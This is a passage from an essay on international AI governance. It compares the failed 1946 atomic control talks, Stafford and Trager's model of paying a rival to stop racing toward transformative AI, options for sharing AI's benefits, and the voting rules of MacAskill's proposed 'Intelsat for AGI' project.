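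Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the outcome, because Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat. Agreement might have required a different Soviet leader, rough military parity or much greater fear of an arms race. If they are right, the episode is poor evidence about how a willing rival would respond to a sincere offer, since the talks involved neither.

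### The missing precedent

Success in 1946 would have set a precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no such precedent among arms control treaties since 1868, and they test this claim on three treaties that might seem to refute it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, which added little to a nuclear deterrent. The ban even suited the major powers, because poorer states could have used these weapons to narrow the military gap with them. The members did not believe they could verify compliance, so they included no verification measures. They signed anyway because a violation would not have threatened their survival.

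The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space. It restricts deployment but not development, so a state that discovered a violation could respond fairly quickly. States can also observe activity in space without sending inspectors into anyone's territory. By the time the superpowers signed, they had largely lost interest in such weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the hardest of the three to dismiss. It barred the development and testing of some missile defences, including space-based ones, and lasted three decades before the United States withdrew. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the strategist Lawrence Freedman's judgement that missile defences would not have changed the strategic balance even without the treaty, but leaders in 1972 could not be sure that the technology would perform poorly for so long. The treaty shows that major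 powers may give up a military option of doubtful value, at least until it improves.

A counterexample would be a major power that stopped developing a weapon its own planners considered important and irreplaceable, and verifiably kept its promise. The planners' assessment would have to predate the signing. Otherwise, one could explain away any successful ban by saying afterwards that the weapon must have been dispensable.

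Several other agreements come close:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 cut battleship fleets but did not end naval development.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles under inspection, but both countries kept missiles on submarines and aircraft.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans development and has intrusive inspections, but its major members had other powerful weapons.

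The last of these weakens a related claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Their main claim still holds, though it may have had very few real tests, because weapons that are both decisive and irreplaceable are rare. Nuclear weapons may be the only clear modern case. The lack of precedent is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not prove that agreement is impossible. A chartered AI would also differ from a ban, because a state that gave up its own most capable AI would receive a share in another one. The terms would determine whether that share was an adequate substitute.

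### The case for an international monopoly over AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea because it avoids a weakness of verified limits on AI. If states keep their own large computing centres and promise not to train models above a certain size, inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work in facilities that governments have strong reasons to keep secret. An international monopoly would instead hold some essential resource, and inspectors would need to check only that no state had enough of it to build a dangerous AI alone.

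Advanced chips would take the place of uranium. The international body might control their supply chain, track the chips and keep its best training methods secret. States and firms could still write code and analyse data. If larger projects keep producing much better AI, the body's head start might also discourage rivals, since a country working alone would have little hope of catching up. Limits on training could instead encourage rivals by keeping many competitors close to the front, where each would be tempted to cheat.

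The 1946 plan assumed that uranium ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that control of the mines was no longer workable, as Summerscales explains. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received a much weaker role, mainly oversight. Better algorithms could likewise make control of chips unworkable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that every six months, progress in computer vision algorithms halves the computing power needed to train a given model. They also concede that if fairly modest AI could help someone make biological weapons, holding the most advanced systems would not remove the need for some form of global verification.

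States would face less inspection but lose sovereignty. They would depend for something vital to their security on an outside institution that a state or group of states might capture. Poorer countries would hesitate to trust richer ones with so much power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the institution might at least be unable to conquer anyone, just as an atomic agency with no bombers could not have delivered a bomb. That reassurance is weak if superintelligence could quickly raise its own army, as MacAskill and Hadshar fear. The less physical force an AI needs to dominate others, the more the institution's members must rely on the charter and on their ability to stop the system.

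### Agreeing before one state is far ahead

A state that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to want rules that protect the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. As a state grows more confident of winning, it wants fewer limits on itself and more on newcomers. Limits that treat everyone equally also require the leader to give up more as its lead grows, until others may have nothing valuable enough to offer in return.

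The events of the 1940s fit this argument, though they also suggest that timing is not enough. In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control. Churchill responded by treating Bohr as a security risk. The two leaders already had a secret wartime lead, and the talks Bohr wanted would have revealed it.

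Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument about timing concerns verified limits, and it applies less well to a monopoly. A large lead makes a monopoly easier to sustain, because no outsider can build a competing system soon, but it also makes the leader less willing to share. If the United States and China are nearly even, each has more reason to insure itself against losing, but the shared project would need both as members, since either could otherwise challenge it.

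An American lead of three to eight months should make such a bargain easier to reach than the atomic monopoly did. But American leaders would have to believe their lead was that short, and in 1946 the official with the best access to secret information overestimated the country's atomic lead by sixteen years.

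## Paying rivals to stop racing

A leading power that fears a race could try to end it without giving up control, by offering its rivals something in return for staying out, much as the nuclear powers offered reactor technology to states that renounced the bomb. Where such deals work, they make a chartered AI less attractive to the leader, which avoids much of the danger of racing and still has sole control of the winning system. Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to find out when a rival would accept such a deal and when the leader would continue to honor it.

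### The race and the deal

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each holds a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every round:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, and failures hurt both states.
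3. Any discovery that pushes the frontier forward may turn out to be *transformative AI*, the breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge, if any, to give the other.

In every round after the breakthrough, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss. Ordinary discoveries also have value. The two states split the value of what they both know equally, and the leader keeps all the value of what it alone knows. If the leader shares a discovery, it therefore loses half of that discovery's value to the laggard.

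Without an agreement, the leader and the laggard may race until one of them wins, or the laggard may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands the laggard one older discovery, so the gap never changes. The leader keeps the breakthrough itself. If the leader ever withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

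The leader gains because it no longer has a competitor for the prize. The laggard gets a steady flow of technology without paying for research. Failures also become rarer because only one state tests new designs and the other receives designs that already work.

All of this depends on the laggard's threat to start racing again. In the model it can restart at full speed after a pause of any length, but a real laboratory that stops work loses staff and skills. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement might let the laggard do research in related areas, as long as the research did not come too close to the breakthrough. That would keep its scientists in practice.

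### Why money is a poor payment

In the simplest bargain, the leader would make the laggard a single large payment to stop racing. The laggard has the money whether it then stops or keeps racing, so the payment cannot affect its choice, which depends only on what it expects from each option. A court could enforce such a contract between two companies, but no court can enforce one between the United States and China.

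Paying in instalments gives the laggard a reason to keep to the deal, because the leader can stop paying if the laggard cheats. But the gap between them grows during the payments, since only the leader is still making discoveries. Each discovery makes the laggard less dangerous, so the leader has less reason to pay the next instalment.

Suppose a laggard would drop out of any race once it was five discoveries behind. When the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying at no risk. At a gap of four, the laggard knows the payments will end with the leader's next discovery, so it may do better to race while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this will not pay at a gap of four either, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first instalment, so the two never make a deal. This is the commitment problem again, except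 that here the payments themselves allow the shift in power that lets the leader stop paying.

The speed of progress affects how badly the deal unravels. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, the stage before the payments stop lasts two and a half rounds on average. At 2%, it lasts 50 rounds, and the laggard may be content to collect the money. Stafford and Trager therefore find cases in which payments work, including some where sharing technology fails. Sharing technology works better than paying when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off.

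Sharing technology avoids the unravelling because the laggard doesn't fall further behind. Its threat stays as strong as it was in the first round, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. But the laggard also stays just as close to the prize, and the leader must accept this for as long as the deal lasts. If a payment left the laggard harmless, the leader could later stop making it.

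### Neither too close nor too far behind

Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI advances are worth little, a race is easiest to prevent if one side is far ahead, because a distant laggard either gives up or accepts a deal. If ordinary advances are very valuable, the two sides cannot reach a deal, whatever the gap between them. If their value is moderate, both sides cooperate only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the *Goldilocks effect*.

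In the main numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each round, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. A state working alone would therefore need 25 rounds on average. Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round. Each state that does research also causes failures, which lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a round. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing is worth −4. Both states value each round 5% less than the one before.

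Stafford and Trager report which side would break the deal at each gap. Solving their equations shows by how much, with the cost of one round's research as the unit:

| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing when a discovery is due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both keep the deal |
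| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up for older technology. A laggard three behind would accept the deal, but the leader is confident enough to refuse. At a gap of two, both sides accept, but the leader expects to gain only 0.8 by sharing, out of a total of about 27, so a modest change in its confidence would end the arrangement.

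A larger penalty for losing the race can help the two sides reach a deal. If the penalty is only 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard would stop racing at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear that it never shares. If the penalty is 6, the leader is more willing to share and the laggard less willing to stop, and both cooperate only at a gap of three. The gap at which a deal works therefore grows with the penalty.

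A lagging state might also try to narrow the gap before it negotiates. In the example, a state three discoveries behind gets a deal only if it closes the gap to two. The prospect of payment could therefore speed up its programme in the short run.

It is hard to say where the United States and China would fall in such a table, because *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of around seven months, while Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries. If a major advance arrives every three and a half months, a seven-month lead is a gap of two discoveries. If AI takes over AI research and a major advance arrives every month, the same lead is a gap of seven, and the leader may no longer see any reason to pay. Such a deal would therefore probably be easier to reach before an intelligence explosion than during one.

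The lagging rival may also be getting much of the leader's knowledge already. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and learns from both its own research and the leader's findings. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, though that figure follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a measurement. Leakage on that scale would weaken the bargain, because the leader can offer only knowledge that the rival would not get anyway. The leader would need to keep its secrets better before it had much to offer.

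Both sides might slow down without any payment if the shared danger were great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment. When the risk of disaster is high, slow development can be stable but unrestrained racing cannot. When the risk is intermediate, either pattern can persist, as in a trust dilemma. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both favour restraint. If governments face an intermediate risk, a small transfer of technology might matter mainly as a sign that each side expects the other to hold back.

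### Cheating that nobody can see

The deal seems to require each side to watch the other closely, because the laggard might do research in secret and the leader might hide its discoveries instead of sharing them. Stafford and Trager therefore test two versions of the model in which one side sees nothing of what the other is doing.

In the first version, the laggard can run a hidden programme while still accepting technology from the leader. Using its secret discoveries extensively would expose the programme, as would any failure it causes. For some parameter values, the laggard still benefits from cheating, and a leader that expects cheating will not share its technology. But the laggard prefers to comply, even though no inspector could catch it, when the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or when failures are frequent or damaging. The expected losses from a long secret effort then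 outweigh the expected gain from winning.

In the second version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it can no longer demand one each time the leader makes one. Instead, the two agree on a timetable, with one transfer every few rounds. Because progress is random, the leader may have a run of bad luck, find it has nothing left that the laggard lacks, and miss a transfer without having cheated. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader cheated, and the deal ends. Stafford and Trager still find that such timetables can work when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and moderately frequent, and each one is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

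These results are encouraging, but every version assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. In reality, Washington and Beijing would each have something to hide. Most of the favourable cases also require the breakthrough to be distant, but governments may become interested in paying for restraint only once it looks close.

Monitoring also becomes more demanding over time, even if the gap stays the same. Gan studies an agreement in which both states pause, and finds that as computing power grows, a victim of cheating has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would at first need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months, because it could put far more chips into a secret project.

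In this example, an agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from cooperating. That condition fails after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. A technology-sharing deal would have the same problem if it froze the laggard's research but let its data centres grow.

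### What a leader could share

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader hands over units of a single good, knowledge. A real agreement would have to specify which goods to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

| What the leader shares | Main cost to the leader | Risk of spreading dangerous AI | Can the leader take it back? |
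|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources: chips, cloud computing, data, training methods, skilled staff | Scarce inputs leave its own projects | High, since the recipient can build its own systems | Cloud computing, yes; chips, data and methods, no |
| Access to models: applications, a connection to the leader's servers, or downloadable weights | Subsidies, computing time and loss of exclusive use | Moderate with monitored access; high with weights | Access to servers, yes; weights, no |
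| Proceeds: cash, tax revenue or shares in AI companies | Direct expense and opposition from voters and shareholders | Low, though the recipient can spend the money on chips | Future payments, yes; past payments, no |

Development resources come closest to the technology-sharing deal, because they keep the recipient able to race. Chips are the most flexible of these resources and the riskiest to give a rival. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cloud computing is safer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could classify what their customers are doing and refuse to train high-risk models. Alternatively, they suggest, designers could one day build adjustable limits into chips, though they caution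 that hardware controls still need a lot of research.

Sharing only one resource may achieve little. A country with data and published methods but too few chips cannot train a frontier model, and neither can a country with chips but too few engineers. A leader could exploit this by supplying everything except one essential input. The recipient would then get less help than it appeared to, and its threat to resume racing would be weaker.

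A leader could also let a rival use its AI over the internet, where it can watch for misuse, filter the answers and cut the connection. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main chatbots in China, so official access would be a real concession. But the rival would learn little about how to build such a system and would fall further behind each year. In terms of Stafford and Trager's argument, such access resembles an instalment of cash, because the leader can end it once the rival is too weak to object.

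By contrast, once a government has a copy of downloadable weights, nobody can withdraw it or reliably limit its use, which makes the gift both credible and dangerous. A leader might reduce the danger by releasing weights that are a generation or two old, or narrow systems for medicine or disaster warning. That would resemble the model's rule of sharing older discoveries, but it would interest Beijing only if the released systems were better than what Chinese companies could already make.

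Money carries the least direct risk and is the most useful to the recipient, which can spend it on anything. It could come from AI companies under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, in which they would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to fund more foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends abroad.

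The record of such promises is poor. In 2023, only five of the 31 donor countries that Dennis and colleagues count met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with the excess to go to a non-profit, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, it was reportedly planning to abandon that model. If wealthy countries rarely meet a modest aid target for poor ones, a rival has little reason to trust a promise of far larger payments over decades.

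Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology can make a race worse. It narrows the gap, so a laggard that was ready to give up may decide it has a chance. In the numerical example, moving a laggard from two discoveries behind to one would turn a partner into a competitor. Sharing is also likely to be most controversial when AI matters most to national security, which is when a leader would most need its rival's restraint.

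### Benefits for countries that are not racing

Most plans for sharing AI's benefits concern countries with no realistic prospect of winning a race. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit-sharing as the fair and safe distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and of access to them. Their framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and taking measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It is meant for the "Global Majority", a term for the developing countries where most people live.

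The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives examples of how this might work. Governments could run shared public infrastructure that offers small, efficient models, multilingual datasets and credits for computing time. Patent pools, which have widened access to medicines, could do the same for AI techniques. Countries could form coalitions around a common need, such as computing power or training, instead of dividing into North and South. A review led by developing countries would record which uses of AI had helped them and which had caused harm.

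Such offers could win a good deal of support for a restrictive agreement, because a country without frontier laboratories gives up little by promising not to build any. A share in AI's benefits might also keep Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperating with American export controls on AI chips, which, as Dennis and colleagues note, depend on their help.

Recipients have reasons to be cautious. A country that comes to rely on foreign AI for its hospitals and public offices may have to make political concessions to keep it, and would be worse off than before if the supplier withdrew. The supplier might also forbid it to develop competing models. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. An agreement between the two powers might leave smaller countries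 with fewer suppliers to choose from.

These plans offer almost nothing that China lacks. China has its own models, engineers and cloud companies, and it promises AI infrastructure to poorer countries itself.

### When benefits are not enough

*Benefit-sharing* gives another state part of what AI produces, such as income, technology or the use of a model, without a say over the AI. *Power-sharing* gives it a say over how the AI is built, directed or used, for example through a veto over the release of new systems. The boundary is not sharp, because benefits can also shift power. A state that receives the weights of a frontier model gets no vote in the leader's project, but it can use its copy as it likes and may become much stronger. Very large payments that the leader could not reverse would also change the balance of power between the two states.

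Benefits may satisfy a state with no AI programme of its own, but a state that has to close a strong programme also gives up its protection. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard two discoveries behind gives up a 24% chance of winning and accepts certain defeat in exchange for older technology. It then suffers the harm of having lost for as long as the winner chooses to inflict it.

The deal does not reduce that cost. Stafford and Trager's game ends at the breakthrough, so neither state can act afterward. A real leader could keep sharing technology and income after winning, and would surely promise to. But if it stopped, the laggard could not punish it by resuming the race, because the race would be over.

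The strength of this objection depends on how bad defeat would be. If the loser of the race loses 8 a round in the example instead of 4, a laggard two discoveries behind refuses the deal and races. It would accept if the leader could credibly reduce that loss under the deal to about 7.7. A small reduction is enough because the laggard would probably lose the race anyway. But the reduction has to last after the leader wins, and a promise of future income would not. A veto or joint control of the data centres might last, provided the leader's AI could not get around it.

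Chinese officials asked to close their country's frontier laboratories would have good reason to ask for power as well as benefits. If they expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they might prefer sabotage to any package of technology and money. A pause that let China keep its chips and staff would be easier for them to accept but would reassure Washington less.

### The leader still wins

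In every version of these bargains, the leader alone controls the breakthrough, so the option of paying its rival to stop racing improves what the leader can expect if it walks away from any talks on a charter.

In the numerical example, when the leader is two discoveries ahead, it expects about 25 from a race and about 37 from the technology-sharing deal, leaving aside what both states already know. A charter would need to offer the leader more than 25 if the only alternative were a race, but more than 37 if the leader can make the deal.

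If a charter kept technology sharing but gave neither state command of the final system, it would remove both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing. The leader's expected payoff would then be about 28.5, which is better than racing but worse than the deal, so a leader that could make the deal would reject the charter.

The comparison changes when the laggard is only one discovery behind, because it then refuses the technology-sharing deal. The race that follows is worth about 21 to the leader and less than 2 to the laggard. The same charter would be worth 28.5 to the leader and 32 to the laggard, so both would prefer it to racing if something could enforce it.

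This result depends on the leader fearing defeat more than it values victory, since losing subtracts 4 a round in the example and winning adds only 1. If the two figures are swapped, the leader expects 48 from racing and rejects the charter. Stafford and Trager also leave out the risk that the winner loses control of its own AI. Paying rivals to stop racing would lower that risk only if the leader used the extra time to make its AI safer.

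Sharing all new findings, rather than only older discoveries, would slow the race itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing laboratories with three that follow a common rule. The competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, while the coordinated ones take 69 months. Under the pessimistic assumptions behind these figures, coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger created by its own research.

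When companies under one government publish their discoveries, foreign rivals can read them too, which is a drawback there but would be the purpose of publication between two governments. But a leading government that shared every discovery immediately would lose its lead, and with it the prize that made the technology-sharing deal worthwhile.

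## What could be offered to the leader

A leader that pays a rival to stop racing stays in control. A chartered AI would require the leader to share control, so other states would have to give it a reason to agree. They could offer something it cannot easily get alone, or threaten to withhold something it already gets from them. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, lists such offers and threats for the United States.

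### Chips and the machines that make them

American AI companies depend on foreign factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, are irreplaceable for now, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar. Governments that host such companies could promise an American-led project priority in deliveries, help the companies expand, or reserve the best chips for the project. They could also threaten to stop deliveries or supply China instead.

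An embargo would stop new chips but leave the United States with those already in its data centres, so its effect depends on how far away AGI is. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, American developers would have 84% of the computing power they would have had after three months, and a quarter after two years. An embargo on ASML's machines alone would take longer to have an effect, because existing factories would keep producing chips.

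MacAskill argues that governments would consider extreme measures if they thought AGI was close, since they might otherwise lose all influence over their future. But by then an embargo would achieve little, so chip suppliers would have to bargain early, while many of their officials still regard AGI as speculative.

A customer that cannot rely on a supplier also has a reason to replace it. The United States once held a similar advantage over Europe in rockets. From 1965 a presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Johnson's *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* of January 1971 explained that Washington would prefer Europe to abandon its own rocket and help pay for the American space programme. In return Washington would sell launches, but would not promise to launch any regional network that failed to win two-thirds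 of the votes in Intelsat's assembly. NASA did launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975, on condition that they carried no commercial traffic, as Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts. By 1979 Europe had its own launcher, Ariane.

The American restrictions therefore gave Washington leverage for about 14 years. If replacing TSMC or ASML took even half as long, an AI race might end first. An AI leader is more likely to escape such leverage by stockpiling enough chips than by learning to make them.

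An embargo would also hurt the countries imposing it. TSMC would lose customers such as Nvidia, and several of the governments involved rely on American military protection. A guarantee of supply is easier to believe than a threat of embargo because the suppliers would profit from it. The guarantee would be worth most to a leader that expected a long race and a shortage of chips.

### Markets, money, people and approval

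Other governments could ban American AI products indefinitely, but the cost to their own economies would rise as the products improved, and Chinese companies might take over the market. If AGI made the American economy grow very quickly, Washington might also care less about foreign customers. The threat of losing trade is more powerful when it comes from the project. Under MacAskill's plan, the project's members would end all AI-related trade with any country that trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member.

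Partners could also share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he proposes that the project pay for runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would contribute in proportion to its 52% share, so it would save money only if the project was less than about 1.9 times as large as the one it would have built alone. If the project was three times as large, the United States would pay 56% more than it would have alone. In return, it would gain a longer lead, which could give it time to pause when a step looked dangerous.

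Money alone may not attract enough skilled people. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build an AI that could leave their own countries powerless, and some Americans might refuse to work for a government project or accept its security rules. An international project could attract both groups. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adds, in a footnote to the newsletter edition, that this could matter most under a president whom AI researchers dislike.

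Governments might also forbid their citizens from working on American AI. But researchers who have settled in California could ignore the order, and a democracy would find it hard to punish them. Any remaining leverage would shrink once AI could do most AI research.

Allies could threaten to build their own AGI, as France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom built Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. Airbus took decades to win most of the market. Today's leading AI companies are all American or Chinese, so a new project could catch up only if the race lasted a long time. Allies could have something to contribute sooner if they bought large numbers of chips and promised to use them only in an international project.

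The value of these offers depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the offer to share costs is relatively persuasive. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will spend almost anything to win, but other countries will also be more willing to carry out drastic threats, including the attacks that already lower the value of racing. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to hold the first view, although the second would make an international project more likely.

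Only other states can provide legitimacy, and the leader can't replace it with a stockpile or a new factory. Allies with a say in American AI would have less reason to fear it and might buy more of it. But a government can build AGI without anyone's approval, so offering legitimacy helps in bargaining only if the leader's officials want it. In the 1960s, American officials wanted legitimacy enough to share a technology they could have kept to themselves.

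### How Intelsat began

The United States could have built a satellite network by itself. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before it had any foreign partners. But the Kennedy administration wanted to win influence in developing countries at the Soviet Union's expense, and a network imposed by Washington would have undermined that aim. The administration also needed other governments to permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

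In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which had to include some Europeans. On certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had that share, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

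European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in exchange for access to the technology, some influence, and a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Both sides expected Europe to be stronger by then. The United States was willing to give up some later influence because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

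The second round of negotiations began in 1969 and took 27 months. According to The American Presidency Project, 73 of the 79 members voted for the result and none voted against it. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

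- At least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes supported it. A member with 40% could prevent this.
- All but three governors supported it, regardless of their weight. To prevent this, the United States needed three other governors on its side, on a board of about twenty.

The United States lost its absolute veto. COMSAT would also hand over management of the system after six years, and members could set up regional networks, which the US government had opposed.

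Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the later stages, explained the concessions in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Use of the system was growing faster in the rest of the world than in the United States, so the American share would have fallen anyway. COMSAT's managers saw that a body with so many members could not remain under American control, and they bargained for a slow handover and a promise that the company would keep getting work. Even so, Washburn thought COMSAT's chairman took the outcome almost as a personal defeat. By 1996, GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, put COMSAT's share at 19%, still the largest of any member.

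Washburn, as a negotiator, had reason to describe his own concessions as inevitable, but the American share did later fall, which supports his account. An American lead in AI, by contrast, might grow. MacAskill's plan would also begin with interim terms, which members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might own the chips it needed and have AI that could replace foreign researchers. Allies that accepted weak terms at first, hoping to improve them later, might have less to bargain with than when they joined.

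### Who could decide what

The founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that had agreed not to train their own frontier models would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

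With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision alone. Ordinary decisions are those the draft treaty does not list as major. They appear to include the budget and changes to the limit on training outside the project, which would start at 10<sup>27</sup> calculations per model.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals it may have, deploying it, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of them, but to pass one it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote from other members.

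The eight other founders would have 15 points in total, just enough to reach two-thirds with the United States, so the nine founders together could overrule everyone else. Even a country that bought every share on sale and won over all the countries in good standing would have only 33%, slightly too little to stop them.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require approval from two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four allies could block a decision the United States wanted. If the eight allies held equal shares, those four would have only 7.5% of the votes. This rule would give small allies real power, but the draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves it out. Under that draft, the United States and one buyer with 15% of the votes could pass a major decision even if every other founder objected.

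The shares without votes could weaken the limits on American power further. The draft does not explain how to count them. If they drop out of the total, the United States' share of the remaining votes rises:

| Who holds the 23% for sale | Do the shares of countries in good standing carry votes? | American share of the votes | Could the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
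| Countries hold all of it | Yes | 52% | No |
| Companies hold all of it, or it is unsold | Yes | 67.5% | Yes, unless two-thirds of founders must also agree |
| Companies hold all of it, or it is unsold | No | 77.6% | Yes, unless two-thirds of founders must also agree |

Countries would need to buy only a little more than one of the 23 percentage points to bring the United States below two-thirds in the second case, but more than 11 in the third. The danger would be greatest at the start, when the project had sold few shares and the United States might be able to amend the treaty by itself. Putting the founders' rule into the treaty would formally remove this danger. To stop the United States from ignoring the votes, MacAskill would add kill switches and divide the model weights among the founders.

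### What the leader would keep

MacAskill openly presents the plan as a way for the United States to "entrench its dominance in AI". The United States would largely control a monopoly on AGI, and he assumes it would refuse a smaller share. He argues that because the other founders would ask for so little, their threats might not need to be very credible, and he thinks the same was true of Intelsat.

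The plan therefore shows how allies might gain some influence over a leading power, but gives less guidance on persuading one to cede control. The United States would keep a veto over every decision and make most of them alone. The clause closest to a charter would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the voting rules worked as MacAskill intends, the United States could not remove that clause alone, though it could stop the other members from strengthening it.

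Guaranteed chips and shared costs might justify the United States giving allies a say over major decisions, although it could buy many of the same things with ordinary contracts. Accepting a chartered AI that could overrule it would be a much larger concession, because the United States would also give up its veto. To justify that, other states would have to offer something that contracts could not provide, such as an end to the race with China.

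### The price of including China

The more control the United States keeps, the less reason China has to join. In the earlier two-state example, the leader needed at least 56 and the rival at least 24 from a shared project worth 95, which left at most 15 for everyone else.

MacAskill's plan gives 25% of the equity to the other founders and countries in good standing. If each member's benefit matched its equity, China would receive about 22 if it bought all the shares on sale. That is less than it expects from racing, and it would have to pay for the shares. The United States would receive about 49, which is also too little. Its control over ordinary decisions might make up the difference, but that control would make the project worth less to China.

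Allies could ease this conflict by making the project more valuable. If they and the countries in good standing received 25%, the project would have to be worth about 107, instead of 95, for both powers to do at least as well as by racing. Reliable chip supplies and extra money might add that much, but giving seats to countries that contributed little would make agreement harder.

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies. He expects them to allow more moral reflection, compromise and trade than authoritarian governments would. He also thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship. Its members would demand safeguards, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a single leader chosen at random.

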